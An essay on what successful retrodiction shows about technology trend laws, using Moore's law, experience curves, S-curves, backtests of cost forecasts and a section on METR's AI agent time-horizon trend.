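# What successful retrodiction does and does not show about technology trend laws

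## Technology trend laws and how they are tested on past data

A technology trend law is a rule that some measure of a technology changes by a steady percentage each year, or each time total output doubles. Two famous examples describe the clock speed of computer processors (how many steps a chip takes per second) and the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the chip's work. Both measures rose about 200-fold between 1986 and 2003, based on figures in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). Clock speeds then stalled at around 3 billion steps per second, while transistor counts kept growing.

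The records of transistor counts and clock speeds both start with the Intel 4004 of 1971, the first microprocessor on a single chip. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, lists it with 2,300 transistors and a top speed of 740,000 steps per second. Clock speeds rose to 3 billion steps per second, or 3 GHz, where they hit what *45-year CPU evolution* (2018) calls the "heat wall". Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* found that transistor counts were still following their earlier exponential trend when AMD's Epyc processors reached 19 billion.

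People who defend trend laws rely heavily on retrodiction, which means checking a rule against data that already exist. In 2003, a rule of steady percentage growth would have matched the records in both charts about equally well, even though one of the two laws was about to fail.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage gets multiplied by the same number every year, so it climbs the same distance on that axis every year, and the result is a straight line. In symbols, if a measure starts at x₀ and grows at a yearly rate r, then after t years

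x = x₀ (1 + r)ᵗ, and therefore log x = log x₀ + t · log(1 + r).

The slope of the line is log(1 + r). The doubling time, meaning how long the quantity takes to double, follows from setting (1 + r)ᵗ equal to 2:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

*Technologies and Computing Paradigms* says clock speed grew 25% a year from 740 kHz to 3 GHz, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.223, or about 3.1 years. The whole rise is roughly 4,000-fold, or twelve doublings, which would take 37 years at that rate. That matches the time from 1971 to 2008, when 3 GHz chips of the manufacturing generation used as the endpoint came out.

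A 200-fold rise in clock speed between 1986 and 2003 needs growth of about 37% a year, well above the long-run average of 25%. Clock speeds then stalled, so the "steady" exponential was an average over periods with quite different growth rates.

### Moore's law and the experience curve

The best-known trend law comes from Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until too many chips come out faulty, so at any date some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that this number had doubled roughly every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn his line through five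 points from 1959 to 1964.

Moore revised his forecast ten years later in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, because one source of past gains, which he called "device and circuit cleverness", was close to used up. This two-year version is what people now call Moore's law, and it has held up well over the long run. TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* reports a rise from 2,300 to 54 billion transistors in five decades, which is about 24.5 doublings, or about one every two years.

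Economists have since used the term "Moore's law" more broadly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) apply it to any technology whose unit cost changes exponentially with time. They write it as p = p₀ e^(μt), where p is the cost and μ is negative if the technology is improving. The rate μ can take any value. In their data, DNA sequencing and transistors get cheaper very fast and milk very slowly.

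The other standard form swaps the calendar for output. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. As Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts, the curves turned into straight lines once both axes were logarithmic. That relation is the experience curve, also called Wright's law:

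cost = a · Q^(−b),

where Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−b). The percentage drop per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. Mishina fitted this curve to the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. The first five delivered in September 1941 took 142,837 hours of direct labour each; by August 1944 the figure was 15,316. The fitted b was 0.472, so labour per airframe fell by 27.9% with every doubling of output.

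If cumulative production Q grows by a steady percentage a year, as e^(gt), then Wright's formula gives a cost that falls as e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) accordingly treats the two laws as not necessarily incompatible. The two are also hard to tell apart in tests on past data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from both and found that in the vast majority of cases the errors had the same sign and a similar size.

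### Three grades of test

"The rule fits the past" can describe three quite different achievements, and a lot of loose argument comes from running them together.

The weakest test is to fit a curve to all the data. An analyst picks a formula, has a computer find the numbers that bring it closest to the points, and reports how close the fit is. Because the same points are used to fit the curve and to score it, a good score is partly guaranteed. The method is also widely used. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes trend extrapolation as fitting the best curve to historical data and then extending it, and notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

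An experience curve can fit past data closely overall and still get the direction of change wrong for months. In Mishina's study of Boeing bomber production, the fitted curve accounts for about 92% of the variation in the logarithm of labour hours. Yet between August and December 1944, as Boeing wound production down, hours per airframe rose from 15,316 to 21,357. The curve could only predict a fall, because cumulative output never decreases. Mishina also found that the errors came in runs instead of falling at random around the line, which usually means that the formula has left something out.

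A held-out test is harder to pass than a test on the data used for the fit, because a rule can match that data well and still forecast badly. In a held-out test, also called hindcasting or backtesting, the analyst fits the rule to data up to some past date and scores it on later data. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies. For each one, they started from a past year, took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years, and extended that trend from the starting year's cost. They compared the result with the actual later costs, then moved on a year and repeated the process. Counting every starting year and every forecast up to 20 years ahead, they made 6,391 forecasts. They also cite earlier work in which error ranges taken from the fit itself were too narrow.

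Hindsight can still affect a held-out test, because the person running it chooses the data and the rule after the outcome is known. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. That choice makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1975 could not have made it, because the full records did not exist yet. More subtly, anyone who now decides to backtest a constant-percentage rule already knows that such rules have a good reputation.

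Only a forecast published before the outcome is certain not to have been influenced by it. The classic success is Moore's 1965 prediction that chips would hold 65,000 components by 1975. The forecast covered a period about twice as long as his data, and the industry reached that number, according to the Computer History Museum.

Two things make the success of Moore's prediction less impressive. First, the museum also describes the prediction as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies adopted it as a target and pushed their engineers to meet it. A forecast that people work to make true is weaker evidence of a regularity that would have held anyway, though it may still be a good guide to what happens next. Second, famous forecasts are mostly the ones that worked. A less famous one appears in *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart for Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity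 Is Near*. The points up to 1999 are observations, while those from 2001 to 2016 come from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap, whose compilers expected clock speeds to keep climbing. On the chart, the observations and forecasts look like a single record.

### What counts as a break

A break is a lasting increase or decrease in a trend's rate that is larger than the trend's past scatter can explain.

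Start with scatter, or noise. The usual picture is of a fixed line with points bouncing around it, so that a bad year leaves no mark on the next one. Farmer and Lafond argue for a different picture, a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock.

In this model, the effect of a bad year is permanent. The shocks accumulate, and after t years their typical total is K√t, where K is the typical size of one year's shock. Costs can therefore move far from the old trend line even though the underlying rate μ has not changed.

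For DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.45, which means that cost falls by about 36% a year, and K at 0.38. If cost fell at half that logarithmic rate for five years, the shortfall would be 5 × 0.225, or about 1.1, and the typical accumulated noise would be 0.38 × √5, or about 0.85. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large, 1.3 times the typical noise, about one time in ten. After ten years at half speed, the shortfall would be 2.25 against typical noise of 1.2, which chance would produce about three times in a hundred. It can therefore take about a decade to confidently call a halved rate a break. This assumes that the shocks are independent and that μ is known exactly. Farmer and Lafond found signs that shocks in neighbouring years are positively correlated, which would make the wait longer.

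A trend can break by slowing down as well as by stopping, though people often say it "broke" when they mean that it stopped. Clock speed nearly stopped rising, while processor performance kept improving at a slower rate. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) puts performance growth at about 50% a year at first and about 22% since 2003, so by the formula above, the doubling time rose from 1.7 years to 3.5. This counts as a break because the rate changed by a lot and stayed changed, but a forecaster who had expected further improvement would still have been right about the direction. On a logarithmic chart, a slowdown bends the line to a shallower slope, while a stop makes it flat. A slowdown may also be too gradual to have a specific date.

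The last thing to rule out is a change in what the numbers measure. Moore's 1965 figure was the component count at the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 charts show the component counts of the most complex chips. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) plots the highest transistor count per chip in each year. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, considers density, the number of transistors per unit of area, the meaningful measure and reports that its doubling time has stretched from two years to more than three. Rupp, looking at counts a few years earlier, saw no bend in the trend. Both can be right, because a chip's transistor count is its density times its area, and manufacturers can make chips bigger. Whether Moore's law has broken therefore depends on which measure defines it.

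The same problem occurs within a single series. Television sets at the end of Farmer and Lafond's record are much better than those at the beginning, so the price per set understates the progress. Making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, and a rise in its price can look like the technology getting worse. Farmer and Lafond kept such series because dropping every doubtful one would have left them with little data.

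### The trend behind forecasts about AI agents

Influential forecasts about AI rest heavily on one fitted line, so how much a good fit shows has become a practical question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that this is growth of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold, a year.

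Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that other well-known charts of a coming AI take-off often reuse METR's concept and data, so forecasts that seem to agree may reflect a single trend. This complaint is partly fair. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole human research staff. Their biggest single input is a different METR estimate, of how much faster Anthropic is now making progress, but they still derive a date from it largely by extending recent trends, such as the labour savings that AI staff report. Based on those extensions, they call for a pause in frontier AI development, or at least a slower pace.

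Extending the trend line has also produced forecasts that were too low. Early in 2026 the longest measured AI time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that her forecasts from only a month before already felt much too conservative.

A miss like that is hard to classify. In 2026 METR also switched to a larger set of tasks, with more long ones and without some that had turned out to be flawed, and its estimate of the growth rate rose in the same update. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method as otherwise unchanged. METR had suspected a speed-up before the switch, but that suspicion was based on six data points.

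## The argument from a good retrodiction to a forecast

The case for extending a trend line, whether for chips or for AI agents, usually goes something like this:

1. The rule correctly predicted past data that nobody had used to fit it.
2. Rules that passed this kind of test have usually gone on holding.
3. Whatever kept the trend going is still in place.
4. So the trend will continue for a stated span.

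People rarely write the argument out. More often they show a chart with a straight line, point out how well the line fits, and leave the reader to infer that the trend will continue. That conclusion means little without a stated time period. For example, in 1990, "clock speeds will keep rising at their usual pace" was a good forecast for the next ten years but a bad one for the next twenty.

Premise 2 is a claim about frequencies, which the next section tests by counting how often trends that fitted the past later broke. Premise 3 is a claim about causes, which is tested by the histories of clock speeds, hard drives and experience curves, and by the later search for features that came before the end of a trend. The two sections on AI time horizons then apply the whole argument to a current case. Premise 1 can be true and still support the conclusion very little, though it seems the safe one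 because it only concerns things that have already happened.

### Popper on trends and laws

The classic objection to this kind of reasoning comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. Popper was criticizing historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out where society is heading, and he had Marxism mainly in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought historicists confused laws with trends. A law holds everywhere and always, while a statement of a trend only records that something moved in one direction at a particular place and time. Popper gave "technical progress" as an example of a trend that encouraged the confusion, so by his standards the phrase "trend law" is close to a contradiction.

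Popper explained the difference between a law and a trend with an example about thread. Suppose that every thread of a certain kind breaks under more than one pound, and that someone hangs two pounds on such a thread. To predict that it will break, we need the law about threads of that kind and a statement of the conditions, in this case the particular thread and weight. Laws produce a trend only while certain conditions last. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, which reprints long passages from Popper's book, includes his example of Marx's trend towards an accumulation of means of production. Popper did not expect that trend to survive in a rapidly shrinking population. He argued that anyone who believes in a trend should keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear.

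For technology, a good retrodiction therefore gives little evidence about premise 3. The test covers a period when the conditions held, so the rule would have passed whether they were about to last five more years or fifty.

*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a blog essay, takes the point much further. It uses the doubling of transistor counts as an example of a trend that isn't guaranteed to continue. It concludes that forecasts of advanced AI differ in kind from climate forecasts, because climate science is based on physical laws and AI forecasts are based only on trends. The essay is partly a reply to the researcher Max Daniel, who had argued that the difference is one of degree, since both kinds of forecast can draw on laws and trends. Daniel seems right. A climate forecast for 2100 needs a forecast of emissions, and emissions follow no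 law of physics. The essay also accepts extrapolating trends as long as it isn't done "arbitrarily far into the future". If both sides accept that, they disagree about how far to extrapolate, which logic alone can't settle.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Technology trends depend on discoveries too, but the argument applies much more to the content of future discoveries than to their pace. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year but can still forecast roughly how many will. Similarly, Moore could not have described every manufacturing technique of the next decade, but his 1965 forecast still came true.

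Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, gives a more modest version of the worry that is harder to answer. Forecasts from trends are unreliable because we don't know all the conditions a trend depends on, and we can never be sure our list of the known ones is complete.

### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

Premise 1 is appealing mostly because of the words "that nobody had used to fit it". Philosophers say that a hypothesis *accommodates* data it was designed to fit, and *predicts* data it fits without having been designed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over which counts for more back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes were fit to impress "the ignorant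 vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction imaginary, because what matters is the data and any other grounds for the hypothesis.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why many people side with Whewell. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more, because 99 correct guesses suggest that she has a reliable method.

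Most philosophers now accept only a weak version of the claim. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) describes it as the view that successful prediction is a symptom of some other good feature, which is what makes the hypothesis more credible. For trend lines, *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober 2004) gives the most useful account of that feature, which is that the formula does not overfit the data. Because real data are noisy, a flexible enough formula can follow the noise as well as the pattern, so that it fits the past closely but forecasts badly. *Model Selection* notes that a better fit is always possible if simplicity is given up. For example, a polynomial with twenty coefficients can pass exactly through twenty yearly readings, but its value for year 21 is worthless as a forecast.

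Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor bases her theory on the early part and then correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees everything before she proposes a theory. If we know nothing about the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to prefer hers, because it suggests that she did not overfit. If both propose the same theory, the history makes no difference. It also makes no difference if we can score the theories directly, for example with a formula that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised:

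score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. Each extra number has to earn its place by improving the fit.

Hitchcock and Sober's account is awkward for people who defend trend laws by retrodiction. A held-out test mainly protects against overfitting, and a constant-percentage rule has very little room to overfit because it has only two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a rate. So on their account, if we already know that the line fits, learning that it came before the data mostly adds little.

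An analyst who fits a trend line also chooses which measure to plot and which year to start from, and these choices act like hidden parameters. Someone who tries six measures and five starting years has thirty lines to pick from. Testing the line on held-out later data helps only if the analyst made these choices before seeing that data.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has one advantage over prediction, because nobody can fake data to suit a hypothesis that does not exist yet. Fraud is not the main worry with transistor counts, but selective reporting may still matter, since a company that has promised to keep up with a famous law has a reason to report whichever figure fits it.

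John Worrall argues that when scientists use data to set a free parameter in a theory, the data support the finished theory only if there is separate reason to believe its core (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers his work). For example, if light is a wave, the bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits give its wavelength. Similarly, if the growth in transistor counts is exponential, fifty years of counts give a doubling time of two years. The counts are much weaker evidence that the growth is exponential, because other curves look almost the same in their early stages.

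### Why the past often cannot separate an exponential from an S-curve

The main rival to steady growth is the logistic curve, the usual formula for an S-curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time when y reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, and the curve is almost the same as the plain exponential

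E = L · e^(k(t − t₀)).

Biologists also treat growth as approximately exponential when a population is far below the number its environment can support. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes that early exponential growth is itself approximately linear.

To see how far the logistic has fallen behind, divide one formula by the other:

y / E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L.

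A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, or log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 of a doubling. The ceiling is still log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings away. At that point, a technology that doubles every two years is less than four months behind the exponential, but fewer than seven more years at the old pace would take it to the ceiling.

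If an analyst had fitted the early exponential ten years ago, when this measure stood at about 0.3% of its ceiling, the forecast for today would be about 11% too high. With yearly shocks as large as those Farmer and Lafond estimated for DRAM, chance alone typically throws a ten-year forecast off by a factor of about three, so the exponential would easily pass the held-out test even though it is the wrong curve.

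Two curves can be compared by their likelihoods. A curve's likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that curve were the true one. The ratio of two likelihoods measures how strongly the data favour one curve over the other, and a ratio of 1 means that they favour neither. The table assumes that the true curve is a logistic that at first doubles every two years, with one reading a year for 20 years. The ratios compare this logistic with the exponential closest to it over those years.

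| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall, in doublings | Doublings left | Ratio if readings bounce by 10% around the curve | Ratio with accumulating, DRAM-sized shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | over 300,000 | 1.2 |

The ratios are even lower than the shortfalls suggest, because an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate can fit most of the bend. In the 10% row, the closest exponential stays within about 2% of the logistic in a typical year. If the scatter is small and each year's error is independent of the last, the two curves become distinguishable at around a quarter of the ceiling, two doublings below it. If shocks accumulate, as Farmer and Lafond think they do, 20 years of data barely distinguish the curves even at half the ceiling.

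Suppose that 30% of similar trends level off within the next few doublings. With a ratio of 1.4, a typical record from a trend that is about to level off would raise the estimated probability of levelling off from 30% to 37%. The estimate still depends almost entirely on the 30%, which has to come from the track record of other trends (premise 2) or from knowledge of what drives this one (premise 3).

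Akaike's formula does not help either, because it would usually select the exponential here even though the logistic is true. The logistic has one more adjustable parameter, so it must improve the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be selected, and the real bend in the 10% row improves it by only about 0.3. Choosing the exponential would do little harm for the next year or two.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. By that standard, a good retrodiction can be a severe test of the claim that a measure has been doubling about every two years. But it is a very weak test of the claim that the measure has many doublings left, because a trend close to its ceiling would usually pass too.

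The logistic is also the easy case, because its growth slows from the start by a small, known proportion. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach exactly half their ceiling, and then slow. Before any of them reaches that point, curves with quite different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many noise-free readings would not be enough to distinguish them, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

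Ordinary processes can produce matching early data and then diverge. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics. In each, 10% of the population differed from the other 90% in immunity and incubation period. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, because the early cases carried almost no information about the larger group. New products can spread in the same way. Early sales come from enthusiasts, and if everyone else behaves differently, the early sales curve doesn't show where sales will level off.

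None of this is evidence that a given trend is an S-curve. When a trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the data give no more support to the claim that it must soon bend than to the claim that it won't. You can learn a lot about a curve's growth rate from its early part but very little about its ceiling, which is also why S-curve forecasts so often go wrong.

### Laws get their names because they fitted

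People call a trend a law only after noticing that it fits the data, so a measure that rises 40% one year and falls the next doesn't get the name. Showing that a law fits the same years of data again therefore proves very little.

Mayo discusses a good parallel, a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting and how well the children adjusted to school. It found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some would probably have looked impressive by chance, so a researcher who picks out the best ones afterwards has not really tested them.

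A trend can also fit past data by luck. Suppose people track 200 technology measures, and each has a 5% chance of following a straight line for 20 years through luck alone. About ten will do so, and all ten will have excellent retrodictions with no steady process behind them. Real measures are probably more reliable than that, since there are usually reasons why technologies keep improving. But a good fit doesn't show whether a law is sound or lucky, because luck and a steady process can produce the same chart.

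Only data from after a law was named are free of this problem, so transistor counts since 1975 are much better evidence for Moore's two-year rule than counts from the few years before.

Popular forecasts show the same effect in a cruder form. *Generalizing from One Trend*, an online essay, cites *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book that took recent gains in share prices as a sign of much larger ones. The dot-com bubble burst shortly afterwards. The essay also cites Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Instead, food production grew along with the population, and calories per person rose. In both cases the trend seemed worth a book because it had recently been so striking.

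The essay's examples are selective too, because it chose failures. A reader points out in a comment below it that simple trend projection did better than the pundits in Philip Tetlock's research on expert forecasts of political and economic events, so extending a trend line can be a weak method and still beat the alternatives.

### Many forecasts, few independent tests

Backtests often include very large numbers of forecasts, but the forecasts overlap, so their number overstates the evidence. For example, suppose a technology has 40 years of yearly cost changes and is tested as Farmer and Lafond did, with five years to set the rate and up to 20 to score it. A 20-year forecast then has 16 possible starting points, and each forecast shares 19 of its 20 scored years with the next. If costs fell unusually fast in one year in the middle of the record, nearly all of the 16 forecasts will be off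 in the same direction. A complete test uses 25 years of data, so a 40-year record is too short for two tests that share no data.

Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. The number of technologies, 53, is a better guide to how much evidence there is, though even that may be too generous, because recessions and energy prices can push many costs in the same direction at once. A few long series can also dominate averages over all the forecasts, because technologies with longer records supply more of them, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* notes about its own error averages.

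The problem is worse for a defence of one particular law. If someone reports that Moore's law passed "hundreds of backtests", those tests all use one history of one industry, divided into hundreds of overlapping periods.

### What a passed test does rule out

A held-out test is still worth running, because many rules fail it. It catches overfitted curves, such as the polynomial with twenty coefficients.

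A successful retrodiction also rules out badly wrong rates. For DRAM, twice the typical ten-year shock comes to 0.24 a year in the logarithm of cost, against an estimated rate of 0.45. One passed ten-year test is therefore consistent with any rate between 0.21 and 0.69, or a cost that falls by 19% to 50% a year. That range is wide, but it excludes a constant cost, and it excludes a fall of two thirds every year, which an extrapolation from two or three good years might have suggested. The range is narrower for technologies with smaller shocks.

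Unstable measures also tend to fail retrodiction. If people keep redefining what they count, or if one unusual product sets each year's record, the rate from one period will give large errors when applied to the next. But retrodiction can miss a gradual change in what drives the measure, such as a slow switch from denser chips to bigger ones.

The test does not show why the rule worked. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers in many fields confuse the power to explain with the power to predict. Her main concern is people who assume that a model which explains well must also predict well, but here the tempting mistake is to assume that a rule which predicts well must also explain. A rule can forecast costs accurately for decades without containing any information about what makes them fall, and a forecaster who has only the rule will not know which changes could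 make it fail.

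## How often trends that fitted the past later broke

The best evidence for premise 2, that rules which passed a held-out test have usually kept holding, comes from Farmer and Lafond, because they scored one simple rule in the same way on dozens of technologies, most of them obscure.

### Fifty-three technologies and a lot of milk

Most of Farmer and Lafond's data come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers mainly took whatever cost records they could find in the literature. The 66 series cover chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. Of the 53 that Farmer and Lafond kept, 39 are chemicals or metals. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and 8,212 counting forecasts of any length.

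A series of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 of these forecasts. The price of milk in the United States has 79 years of data, so it supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, and about a fifth of the 6,391. The median series has 15 years, one year too short to test even one ten-year forecast. Only nine technologies can test a forecast 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight leaves the results much the same. This addresses milk's large share of the forecasts, but not the short records of the other technologies.

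### How forecast errors grow

Suppose that costs follow their random walk with drift, with independent yearly shocks of typical size K. Then the expected squared error of a forecast, in the logarithm of cost, is

K² (τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the forecast span in years and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate.

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, whose typical total is K√τ, or K²τ when squared. The second term comes from not knowing the true rate. A forecaster who misjudges the rate repeats the mistake every year, so this error grows in proportion to τ and its square in proportion to τ². More past data make the error smaller. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back.

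Take a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with K = 0.10, which is roughly normal for that speed in their data. For a ten-year forecast from five years of data, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30. Its square root is about 5.5, so the typical error is 0.55 in the logarithm, or a factor of 1.7. The forecast is that cost will drop to 37% of today's level, and anything from 21% to 64% would be an ordinary result. With 16 years of data the bracket shrinks to about 16, and the typical error to a factor of 1.5. (There is an extra complication. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, and with m = 5 this doubles the expected squared error measured in units of the estimated K.)

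The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to the positive correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. In their extended model, each year's change includes a share θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the size of the errors at nearly every span from one to 20 years, and it also matched their distribution.

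Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the forecast errors, although estimates from the individual series average only about 0.25. They point out that such short series give poor estimates of θ. Another possibility is that some underlying rates changed, and that a larger θ fitted the resulting errors because the model had no other way to account for them.

Two further results bear on premise 2. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years, by roughly the amount a constant rate would imply. If rates changed often, adding older data would eventually make forecasts worse. The improvement is probably the study's best evidence that breaks are not routine. However, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast over long periods. This bias is not statistically significant up to 11 years, and beyond that the data cover few technologies.

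### Breaks that this data set could miss

Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break and report several clear examples in their data, but they think breaks are "not so large and so common" as to defeat forecasting. They mention one example from related work: the cost of building coal power plants fell for decades, then began rising around 1980. It is hard to tell at the time whether a trend has broken. For example, prices of solar modules (the panels themselves, without installation) strayed far from the trend line in the early 2000s, yet their long-run fall still averaged about 10% a year.

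Their claim is weaker than it sounds, because noise can mask a halved rate for years, as it did in the DRAM example. If the technology that gets 10% cheaper a year slows to half that rate, the shortfall after ten years is about 0.5 in the logarithm of cost. The typical error of a ten-year forecast from five years of data, with θ = 0.63, is about 0.7, so the test can't show that such breaks are rare.

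Dropping 13 technologies on the basis of their full records also favours trends that lasted. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would drop out, even though this is the case forecasters worry about. The 13 are a fifth of the original 66, but some of them, such as crude oil and corn, probably never had a steady trend to break, so a fifth overstates the share of broken trends that the selection hides. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis on random halves of the remaining 53, and the results held up. This suggests that the results don't depend on which of the 53 they used, but it doesn't test the effect of removing the other 13.

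The chemical records have a different problem. Much of this data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so the series stop there. Most of the products are plastics, fibres and solvents made from oil or gas. The price of crude oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and more than doubled again at the end of the decade. It is hard to see how ethylene or polystyrene could have kept getting 5% to 10% cheaper every year through that. The data set covers only the years before these price rises, so it can't show which trends later resumed. A forecaster in 1972 could have had an excellent backtest on dozens of chemicals just before a shock hit most of them together.

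Gradual changes are hard to see in a short record. A rate that drifts from 8% a year to 4% over three decades looks nearly constant in a 15-year record.

### The solar forecast, thirteen years on

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of future solar module prices. From 33 years of data, they estimated that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.10 a year, so modules became about 10% cheaper each year, and that K = 0.15. Starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, they gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013.

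That 5% comes from the error formula. Over 17 years, the logarithm of the price is expected to fall by 1.7. The bracketed term in the formula is 17 + 17²/33, or about 25.8, which gives a typical error of 0.76 if shocks are independent. With autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63), the typical error rises to 1.03. If prices did not fall at all, the forecast would then miss by about 1.65 typical errors, which happens about 5% of the time. With independent shocks the probability would be only about 1%, so most of the 5% comes from the autocorrelation.

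For 2026, the same method gives a middle forecast of $0.22 in 2013 dollars. The prices below are the September prices from *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026), converted to 2013 dollars assuming about 40% general inflation since 2013.

| | Price per watt, 2026 dollars | Price per watt, 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast for 2026 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| China | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| India | 0.14–0.25 | 0.10–0.18 |
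| United States | 0.30 | 0.21 |

American buyers paid almost exactly what the trend line implied for solar modules. In China the price fell by about 16% a year instead of 10%, ending near the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution. Solar therefore either followed its trend or beat it by a wide margin, depending on which country's price we use. The original series used a single worldwide price, and most modules come from China, so the forecast was probably too high overall.

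Still, this forecast was easy to get right. Its 95% range for 2026 runs from about $0.04 to $1.25 in 2013 dollars, so even a price well above the 2013 level would have counted as a success. The prediction that prices would fall is more impressive and now looks safe, since modules would have to cost about $1.15 in today's money to return to the 2013 price by 2030.

Recent module prices also reflect things other than technology. According to *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026), a news report on new American trade rules, prices are rising in the major markets even though manufacturers still have too much capacity. Excess capacity can push prices below what modules cost to make, and trade barriers can push them above it, so a forecaster who fits a line to prices is also forecasting excess capacity and trade policy.

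### Breaks in the other direction

Recent surprises in energy have been speedups, whereas people who worry about breaks mostly mean slowdowns. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts made as if from various past years. The forecasts came from formal interviews with experts and from four statistical models based on either time or total deployment.

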